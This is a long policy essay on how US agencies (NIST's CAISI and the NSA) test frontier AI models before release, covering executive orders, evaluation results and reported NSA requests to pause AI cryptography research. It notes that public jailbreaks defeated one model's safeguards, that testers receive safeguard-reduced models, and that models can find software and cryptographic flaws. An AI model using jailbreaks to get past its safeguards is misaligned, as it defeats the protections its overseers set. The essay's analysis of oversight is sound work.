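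In a pre-deployment test, testers examine an AI model before its developer releases it. The developer gives them access for a limited period, and they try to find out what the model could help someone do, such as break into a computer network or work with a dangerous virus. They report to the developer while there is still time to change the model or its safeguards.

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and may add filters that block them. A tester who asks such a model for help with an attack may get only a refusal, which doesn't show whether the model could have helped. So companies frequently give the government versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

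A model's abilities without its safeguards matter because people often get around the safeguards. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat safeguards, and most of them worked, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The testers also asked the model questions with known answers, had scientists probe it as it worked, and ran it as an agent, giving it software tools and letting it take a series of steps toward a goal.

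The NSA had a part in the two institutes' next joint test, of OpenAI's o1. US AISI tested o1 on 40 puzzles from public hacking competitions (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In each, the model had to break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. It had ten attempts at each puzzle and could send up to 100 messages per attempt.

o1 solved 18 of the 40 puzzles (45 percent) at least once, and the best of four older models solved 14 (35 percent). The standard error on each percentage was about eight points, so a different set of puzzles might have produced a smaller gap or none. On these puzzles, however, o1 solved every one that any of the other models had solved and three more, all in cryptography.

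Software scored the models by checking whether they had found the flag. Specialists from the institute, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then read transcripts of the attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the puzzles were and how well the models might do at real attacks, neither of which the flag count measures. The NSA therefore advised on a test that NIST's staff had designed and run.

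The institutes warned against taking their results as a sign that a model was "safe or appropriate for release." They had little time and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a determined user might get more out of the model than they did. OpenAI received their initial findings before the release but did not need their approval.

### The October 2024 memorandum

In October 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, which divided the testing among agencies (White House, 2024). The AI Safety Institute became AI companies' primary point of contact in the government. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would normally tell the developer.

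| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AI Safety Institute | The NSA's AI Security Center |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Energy Department |
| Chemical and biological weapons | AI Safety Institute | The institute and the Energy and Homeland Security Departments plan them; Energy runs a pilot project |
| Models that act harmfully on their own | AI Safety Institute | No agency named |

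The NSA had 120 days to develop, in coordination with the institute, "rapid systematic classified testing" of how far a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department had the same deadline for its nuclear tests, which could draw on secret weapons data. Some tests have to be classified because the correct answers are secret. An NSA tester might want to know whether a model can find a software flaw that only the agency knows about, but couldn't include that flaw in a public test without revealing it.

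The memorandum divided responsibility by type of test, whereas the law on cryptography divides it by type of computer system. The same model could go to the institute for unclassified cyber tests and to the NSA for classified ones. The older division survived only where an agency wanted to use a model for national security work. The agency then had to evaluate the model for that purpose itself, and the institute had no part in the decision.

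All agencies that tested AI models had to send their results to the institute within 30 days, so the NSA was supposed to share information with NIST. Under the 1989 memorandum, by contrast, NIST had to take its own projects to a joint panel before it could disclose them. But the agencies' duty to share results was subject to the rules protecting classified information, which could be a large exception. In 1990 only a few senior NIST officials could read the NSA's reasons for its signature algorithm, and a report on a model's skill at secret methods of attack might have just as few readers.

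### The TRAINS Taskforce

On November 20, 2024, the institute announced a group to coordinate this work, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its first members came from:

- the Commerce Department, whose AI Safety Institute chaired it;
- the Defense Department, including its chief AI office and the NSA;
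- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and
- the National Institutes of Health.

The members were to develop new tests and assess risks together, and to take part in red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

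The NSA had a weaker position on the taskforce than on the Technical Working Group of 1989, where it chose half the members and could delay a civilian project. It was one of several members under a civilian chair, and NIST's announcement gave no member the power to stop a test or withhold a result. But NIST did not break down the taskforce's work by agency, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the cyber testing depended on the NSA.

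### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in CustomsMobile's copy of the U.S. Code. The institute that grew out of the order remained, and on June 3 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security."

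The division of labor changed less than this language might suggest. CAISI stayed inside NIST, remained the companies' main contact and continued to lead unclassified tests under voluntary agreements. It was to work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on methods and evaluations. Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The 2024 memorandum had also asked for tests, where appropriate, of risks to privacy, civil rights and free expression, which are not on Lutnick's list.

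CAISI also gained the tasks of comparing American and foreign AI systems, looking for backdoors in adversaries' models, and representing the country abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The last task gave CAISI a mild version of the NSA's conflict between two missions, since it now had to defend the commercial interests of companies whose models it tested.

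The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, confirmed the civilian lead. CAISI would evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers and with agencies that had expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. The plan's section on these tests mentions "national security agencies" twice but does not name the NSA. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) praised the section but pointed out that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and what the agencies did.

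Besides measuring what the companies' models could do, CAISI helped look for security flaws. In July 2025 it did this with OpenAI for ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Both OpenAI and Anthropic later described improvements they had made as a result of such work, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). Companies let the government test their models, though no one could make them, partly because they got expert help in finding problems before an attacker did.

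### More companies and classified settings

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that it had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that the companies had not yet released.

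The agreements also allowed for testing in classified settings. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* treated such tests as settled, but NIST wrote only that the agreements "support" them. Either way, the division between unclassified work for NIST and classified work for the NSA had become less sharp, because a company could now sign one agreement with a civilian office that covered both kinds of test, and evaluators from other agencies could take part. The NSA might still do much of a classified cyber test, but CAISI had negotiated the access.

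Industry groups welcomed this. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was "the right institutional home" for the work. Companies stood to benefit from a voluntary program that let them deal with a single office, so their support is weak evidence that the tests were rigorous. In the same article, Nextgov/FCW reported that the administration was already considering an executive order on testing models before release.

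### What outsiders could check

Four days before announcing the new agreements, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek had already released the model for anyone to download, so this was not a pre-deployment test. The evaluation shows how CAISI worked and how much it was willing to explain about its work.

CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in five subjects. The table compares DeepSeek's model with one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

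| Subject | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 71% | 46% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 81% | 79% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 78% | 60% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 79% | 72% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 96% | 91% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 46% | 79% | 63% |
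| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 100% | 92% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 99% | 94% |
| All subjects | Overall score | 800 | 1260 | 999 |

To get the overall score, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It treated each model as a student with an ability *θ* and each task as a question with a difficulty *δ*. The chance that the model solves the task is then

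*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, giving each of the five subjects equal weight. It then converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than DeepSeek's model, which multiplies the odds by about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

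CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the best American models, compared with about two months going by DeepSeek's own figures. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model matched or nearly matched Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but was 14 to 17 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which DeepSeek had included in its report.

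Outside researchers with enough computing power could check much of this by downloading the model and repeating the public tests, using the settings and spending limits that CAISI published. CAISI had also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond to make sure it was running the model properly. It had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well.

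But the eight-month figure depends most on three tests, and the tasks in two of them, the ARC-AGI-2 set and CAISI's own PortBench, are not public. On the third, the cyber test, CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on only some of the tasks and estimated the rest. Testers have a good reason to keep questions private, because a model may have seen public ones during its training, which can make the test less informative. Cryptography differs in this respect, because cryptographers gain confidence in an algorithm by publishing it for others to attack.

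The results on cost are some reassurance about CAISI's independence. DeepSeek's model was cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks, by up to 53 percent. An earlier evaluation, in September 2025, found DeepSeek's models more expensive, and Lutnick used it to declare that "American AI dominates," according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI could evidently still publish a result that undercut his message. The 2025 evaluation used private benchmarks that CAISI built with "other federal agencies," which the announcement did not name.

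Outsiders knew far less about American models. NIST's list of the unit's publications includes only a handful of model evaluations from before May 2026. The detailed reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 date from 2024, and the later ones in this period mostly concern Chinese models. NIST therefore kept most of the more than 40 evaluations to itself, its partners and the companies. Unreleased models contain trade secrets, and a company might refuse access if it expected NIST to publish the results. But the public could examine CAISI's methods in detail mainly when the developer was a foreign competitor, and could not see whether an American company had fixed the problems testers found.

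### Agreements and directives instead of a statute

NIST's authority over civilian cryptography comes from an act of Congress, so a president cannot remove it with a directive. AI model testing had no comparable basis. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 added a section on AI to NIST's governing law (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, 2024). That section gave NIST general work on AI standards and probably supports voluntary testing, but Congress passed it almost three years before the AI Safety Institute existed, and it did not divide any testing between NIST and the NSA. The 2024 memorandum made that division, and Lutnick's statement and the Action Plan later reaffirmed CAISI's lead.

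The companies' promises were no firmer. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the first two agreements as not legally binding. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, noted that CAISI also had no power to issue regulations. A company could refuse to hand over a model, or release it before testing was finished, without breaking any rule CAISI could enforce.

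NIST's validation program gives it leverage over companies that sell encryption to the government, but CAISI had no similar leverage over AI developers. The closest it came was an agreement to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate models for USAi, a federal AI platform.

NIST's and the NSA's roles in AI testing both depended on the president, and no statute protected NIST's lead as one does in cryptography. This weak legal footing mattered most for the balance between the two agencies.

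In June 2026, President Trump replaced the 2024 memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also cancels the guidance issued under the old memorandum. This ended the formal assignment of classified cyber tests to the NSA and every agency's duty to send its results to NIST's testers within 30 days. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the administration blamed the old memorandum for "ideological mandates" and for dependence on single suppliers, neither of which concerns who should test models. The new memorandum gives the NSA several tasks, including work on methods for testing AI. It does not mention NIST or CAISI, and it is not addressed to the Secretary of Commerce.

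## Executive Order 14409 and the NSA's part in testing AI since June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, three days before he replaced the 2024 memorandum that had divided AI testing between NIST and the NSA. The order created a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model," and the NSA's director makes at least part of the decision about which models qualify. NIST has only an advisory role. In December, several news outlets reported that the NSA had gone further than the order and asked the leading AI companies to pause research on breaking codes.

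### What Section 3 sets up

Section 3 of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gives most of the work to the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had 60 days, until August 1, to build the tests and design a framework through which companies could offer their models to the government.

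| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities, and determine the threshold for a covered frontier model | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST |
| Make "such a determination" | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Defense Department |
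| Design a voluntary framework for access to models | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser and NIST |

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary for Congress, lists NIST as taking part in the framework but not in the tests. The order gives NIST a slightly larger role, because the duty to consult it appears in the opening words of Section 3 and so covers both tasks. But NIST is not on the list of people the NSA's director must consult on the determination, so the director may ask its opinion but has no duty to. The list's open-ended last category, "other representatives of the Department of War" (the administration's name for the Defense Department), does not cover NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department.

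The order does not mention CAISI, the NIST unit that had led the civilian tests. It covers only cyber capabilities, so it did not reassign CAISI's work on biological and chemical dangers or cancel CAISI's agreements with companies.

For a company that takes part, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model.
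2. Government testers measure the model against the classified benchmarks.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners."
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

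The government's early access lasts at most 30 days and ends when the company releases the model to partners, not to the public. If a company planned to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on October 1, the government could have it from September 1 at the earliest. The company could also offer only three days of access. The order sets no date for the public release and gives the government no power to delay it.

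Being a trusted partner could be valuable. A bank that gets a model a month before banks outside the group can search its own software for flaws before criminals can use the same model to find them. Elsewhere, the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get this kind of help. It has no rule for what happens if the developer and the government disagree about whom to trust.

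### Which decision belongs to the NSA's director

Section 3 of the order directs the three agencies to build the tests, "determine the threshold" at which a model should become a covered frontier model, and share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate." The next sentence, the most important in the section, gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, but it is unclear which determination this means.

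The most natural reading is that the director sets the threshold, because the paragraph requires no other determination. On that reading, however, the order assigns the same job to three agencies in one sentence and to the director in the next. The drafters may have meant the agencies to propose a threshold and the director to approve it.

Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* instead describes the director as deciding which models meet the threshold. This reading avoids the overlap, because the agencies would set the threshold and the director would apply it. It also fits a later paragraph of the order, which lets developers ask the government "to determine whether" a model qualifies. However, that paragraph refers only to "the Federal Government," and the drafters could easily have named the NSA if they had meant it.

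Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, read the sentence another way. He wrote in a letter dated June 26 that the order empowers the director to decide when it is appropriate to share assessments with developers and researchers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). This is the least natural reading, because the order never calls the sharing of results a determination. If it is right, though, the NSA can keep a company from learning how its own model performed.

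The director could also have authority over both the threshold and individual models. Suppose the agencies write 100 classified hacking tasks and propose covering any model that completes at least 60, and a new model completes 57. If the director controls the threshold, he can lower it to 55, which would cover this model and any other that completes at least 55. If he controls only individual designations, the threshold stays at 60, but he could still designate this model because the testers ran out of time.

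The NSA has some reason to prefer a low threshold, since more models would then fall within the framework and the agency could ask for early access to them. It would have to consult the other officials, but they could not overrule its director, and the order provides no appeal. A developer may not be able to tell how close its model is to the threshold because the tests are classified, whereas anyone can read and dispute the civilian encryption standards.

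### The promise not to license

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. A company can therefore ignore the framework, or take part and then release its model against the government's advice, without violating the order.

The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the tests will miss important models if major developers decline to take part or if the agencies define covered models too narrowly, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also noted that companies that take part may face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models, and that the government would collect sensitive details about many companies' models in its own computer systems, which would make those systems a target. The order came with no new money, and the Service found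 it unclear which organizations would do technical work such as writing the benchmarks.

But the clause restricts only what Section 3 can authorize. The government keeps its powers under other laws, and the administration has used some of them. According to the same Congressional Research Service summary, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA itself temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model during an export control dispute between the company and the administration. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

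The government is also a large customer. A company that wants federal contracts, or fears an export order, has good reason to accept an invitation that it could legally refuse. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in its headline. That goes beyond the text of the order, but it may be a fair description of how the arrangement works. Whether it is depends on what happens to a company that refuses, and no company has publicly done so.

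### The reported halt to CAISI's publications

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI because of national security concerns. Senator Budd wrote in his letter that reports indicated CAISI had received instructions to stop publishing the results of its tests of frontier models. He cited the newspaper and did not claim to have seen an instruction, so his letter does not independently confirm the report.

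Budd addressed the letter to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House science director Michael Kratsios, and sent a copy to General Joshua Rudd, the director of the NSA. He praised the NSA's expertise and supported its work on AI, but wanted CAISI to continue alongside the NSA and to publish "to the extent possible." He argued that publishing results helps other researchers and companies, and cited the reports in which CAISI had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

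There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A detailed report on an American model's hacking skills could show criminals which model to use and which kinds of attack to try, and could reveal what the government's testers know how to look for. But this case is weak for the DeepSeek evaluations, because outsiders could already repeat much of that work. Stopping such reports would keep little from an adversary and would remove the best evidence outsiders had of how well CAISI did its work.

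A halt would also make CAISI more like the NSA, since both would test models and report privately to companies and officials. The public would then learn about a model's dangers mainly from its developer, which wants to sell it.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies' deadline for the framework was August 1. In August, the White House told major developers that the testing program would not include open-weight models, according to Defense One. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download and change it. A closed model stays on its developer's computers.

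This exclusion is strange from a security point of view. If someone finds a new danger in a closed model after its release, the developer can add a filter or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall downloaded copies, and users can remove its safeguards, so testing before release matters more for these models. The government can still test an open-weight model after its release, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, but by then it is too late to fix the copies in circulation. The White House may have thought that an early-access period made little sense for a product that everyone would soon have, or that small developers could not manage it.

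By October 13, the administration had not released the framework to the public. Conner wrote that this left unclear which models the framework covered and who was allowed to see it. It was also unclear whether a company that joined could still share its models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested models jointly with CAISI's predecessor, so a ban on sharing could have removed a useful second opinion.

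Outsiders cannot tell from the order alone how the agencies settled the ambiguity about the director's determination. The agencies may have resolved it sensibly in the framework, which presumably also contains the rules on confidentiality and on how the government may use the models. Those rules matter a good deal when one of the testers is an intelligence agency.

### The NSA as a tester and a user

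The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Bethesda, Maryland, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One. Kosiba said the agency was having many conversations with frontier AI companies, but did not name them or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model.

His remark was about more than testing. Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving one for security tests. In his June memorandum on AI and national security, Trump had told defense and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay, so the NSA would want the models for its own work even if it had no part in the testing program.

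The NSA was already using some frontier models. In spring 2026, Reuters' *US security agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) relayed an Axios report that the NSA had Mythos Preview, an early version of the model Anthropic had withheld from public release because it could find and exploit software flaws. Reuters could not verify the report at the time. Defense One later cited current and former officials who had told *The New York Times* that the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally. They said the agency used the model to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

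The NSA did this while its parent, the Defense Department, was in a legal fight with Anthropic. The department had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to relax limits on certain military uses of its models. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The NSA got exceptions, apparently because its need for the model outweighed the department's dispute with the company.

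The reported uses match the NSA's two missions, which conflict when American and Chinese networks run the same software. If NSA testers use an unreleased model to find a flaw in a widely used program, they could report it to the program's maker or keep it secret and exploit it.

The order contains two partial safeguards against this. The government's access to covered models is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality and use, so a developer could in principle insist that the NSA use the model only for testing, not for operations. The order also set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Treasury, a civilian department, leads it and only consults the NSA about forming it. But the order doesn't oblige the NSA to give the clearinghouse every flaw it finds. The government decides whether to disclose such flaws or keep them secret through a separate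 procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Soghoian (2026) argued that this process is tilted toward secrecy.

Using the models may also make the NSA better at testing them. People who try every day to break into well-defended networks know which tasks are realistic, which is why NSA specialists were asked to review CAISI's tests of OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Kosiba promised that people would "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. That promise addresses illegal surveillance but not the conflict between the two missions, because it can be lawful for the NSA to keep a software flaw secret.

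### The accord and the task force

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, and an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use the term, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). NIST and the NSA therefore now write "SI" in their official statements.

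A Super Intelligence Task Force oversees this work. On December 3, the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The outside auditors are a check that neither NIST nor the NSA runs, but their value will depend on the minimum standards for internal controls due at the end of January 2027.

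Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies, to lead the task force. In the Axios report *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) concluded that the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" influenced the choice. VandeHei did not attribute this to anyone, and a president could pick an intelligence chief for other reasons. Still, the appointment fits the pattern since June. By contrast, the interagency group on AI risks in 2024 had a chair from the Commerce Department, and the NSA was one member among many.

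VandeHei also wrote that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for dangers. This is an overstatement, since CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. The claim is much closer to the truth for codebreaking, which soon became the most urgent problem, because no civilian agency matches the NSA's expertise there.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI found

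On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), their researchers made the discoveries separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they affect every product that uses the algorithms, even if it implements them correctly. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

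These discoveries were behind the NSA's post-quantum advisory of December 2. The companies also said the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's published papers on lattices, which rules out one explanation then circulating for the advisory. They did not name the algorithms. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that someone had broken P-256, but cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" in a looser sense than most people do. His report agrees with what Filippo Valsorda had inferred from the NSA's guidance, though the evidence is still only one unnamed source and one inference.

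Anthropic and OpenAI said they promptly told the government about their discoveries and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when." They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't check how promptly they reported them. Both companies also moved up their own switch to the new standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. That decision is better evidence of how serious they think the problem is than their reassurances are, because switching is expensive and neither company had to announce it.

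According to VandeHei, the companies had told the NSA and CAISI about their unexpectedly fast progress. If so, CAISI, which is part of NIST, knew about the problem before the public did. It is less clear what NIST's cryptographers knew. In a statement on December 3, NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed the research "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organizations to adopt those standards faster and said it was urgent to re-evaluate its projections in light of what AI can do.

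Soghoian pointed out that the research NIST had assessed seemed to be the published lattice papers, not the private findings that had caused the alarm. NIST named no algorithms and did not link to the statement from its home page. It said it was reviewing the older standards and would soon set earlier dates for retiring them. But NIST, which writes the civilian standards, had told the public less about their condition than the NSA had, and the NSA has no authority over civilian users.

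Soghoian also asked whether the NSA had found the weaknesses first. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed, and the NSA claims to be the largest employer of mathematicians in the country. If it already knew, it could have been reading foreign messages for years while leaving American ones exposed. Nothing public shows that the agency knew of these particular weaknesses. Its decision to drop P-256 in 2015 might suggest that it did, but that decision has several possible innocent explanations.

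### The reported pause in codebreaking research

The joint statement of December 5 did not mention any request to stop the research, although the press had already reported one. On November 30, The Information reported that OpenAI had paused some of its cryptographic work, but Reuters's account of that story mentions no request. On December 3, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused research at the NSA's request. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the Times story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency.

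A Reuters story on December 6, reprinted as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), added a third company, Google. Two unnamed people said Google had also paused at the NSA's request and had nearly halted its cryptographic research in November. One of them said Anthropic had been waiting since October. VandeHei's account, published the same day, instead attributes the request to "the Trump administration," describes private conversations going back to the summer, and leaves open whether every company complied.

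These accounts are reasonably consistent, since the government could have raised the subject in the summer and made its requests at different times in the fall. But they all rely on unnamed sources, some of whom may have spoken to more than one outlet, so the three reports of a request may not be independent.

#### The proposed rules

Reuters's sources said the NSA had also shown the companies proposed rules. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, and the NSA would get a "first look" at any significant finding. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them.

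Such rules would reach well beyond Executive Order 14409, which concerns access to finished or nearly finished models, not what researchers may study. They would also go beyond the NSA's authority over cryptography, which covers national security systems. The government often requires clearances for private employees who work on its secret projects but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. According to Reuters, the rules would be the strictest American control on cryptography since the export rules of the 1990s. The Commerce Department, which has traditionally handled the spread of such technology, did not immediately respond to Reuters's questions.

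The case for a pause is that a finding can do harm before anyone publishes it. VandeHei wrote that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Replacing an algorithm takes years, so a thief would have plenty of time to use the stolen work. The AI companies are also responsible for their own security, and the government may not trust them to keep such a finding secret.

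Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies could do the same research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their statement, which defended testing models' cryptographic abilities as good practice and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The statement does not openly complain about the NSA, but the inclusion of Goldwasser's view suggests that someone had asked the companies to slow down.

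One of Reuters's sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by almost two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause used up about two-thirds of the lead. The source's figures may reflect the frustration that both sources described among researchers at the companies. In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek was eight months behind, in which case the same delay would use up just under a quarter of the lead.

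The clearance rule would also cause a problem because AI companies employ many foreign researchers, who generally could not get American clearances. One source said that the government could classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and then bar them from reading it. The rule is meant to protect American codes, but it could push some of the people best able to test them to work elsewhere.

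The risk of theft is a good reason to guard the findings closely, which the companies say they are doing, but a weaker reason to stop the search. If a model can find a flaw in an algorithm, the government needs to know about it to decide what to replace first, and a pause delays that knowledge for defenders too. A short pause while the companies improved their security would be easier to defend than an open-ended one. The reports do not make clear which kind the NSA had in mind.

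#### What the NSA has confirmed

The official record supports only part of the story. In a joint statement on December 2, ONCD, NSA, and CISA confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and that the government had consulted the companies about the danger. They called this "partnership and collaboration." The companies have confirmed the findings, the consultations, and new safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

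Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to confirming the pause. On a podcast released on December 6, he called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to claim the power to decide who sees such work and when. His remarks imply that the government had made some decision about the research and that OpenAI accepted it, but he did not say that the NSA had asked for a pause. OpenAI declined to comment further to Reuters, and Anthropic, Google and the NSA did not respond.

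On December 8, the NSA said it was not slowing AI and pushed back on the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs* (Barrett, 2026). *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the same day that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptographic research. Both accounts can be accurate, because the NSA could truthfully say it was not slowing AI as a whole even if it had asked three companies to stop work on one subject. The NSA has not confirmed the request, and its general denial does not rule it out.

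Soghoian wrote that the NSA had "already shut down" the companies' research, which is stronger than the evidence supports. Reuters's sources described companies that stopped when the agency asked, and nobody has reported a legal order. The difference matters because a company that agreed to a request can later decide to resume its research.

#### The models held back

VandeHei claimed more broadly that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and "occasionally slows" them. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models." He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" but praised it as "smart, proactive thinking."

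This is the least well supported part of his report. It does not identify the models, their developers or the dates, and it cites no source, named or unnamed. "Rejected" could mean that officials persuaded a company to delay a release, or that they refused to let a federal agency use a model. The second would be much less remarkable. The claim is still plausible, because the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to one model earlier in the year.

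If officials have been rejecting models, their authority cannot come from Section 3 of the order, which expressly creates no power to license a release or approve it in advance. They would have had to use some other law, such as export controls, or rely on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government. A company could challenge a formal export order in court, but it would have much more trouble challenging a request that neither side admits to.

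## What the cryptographic precedent implies for the testing of AI

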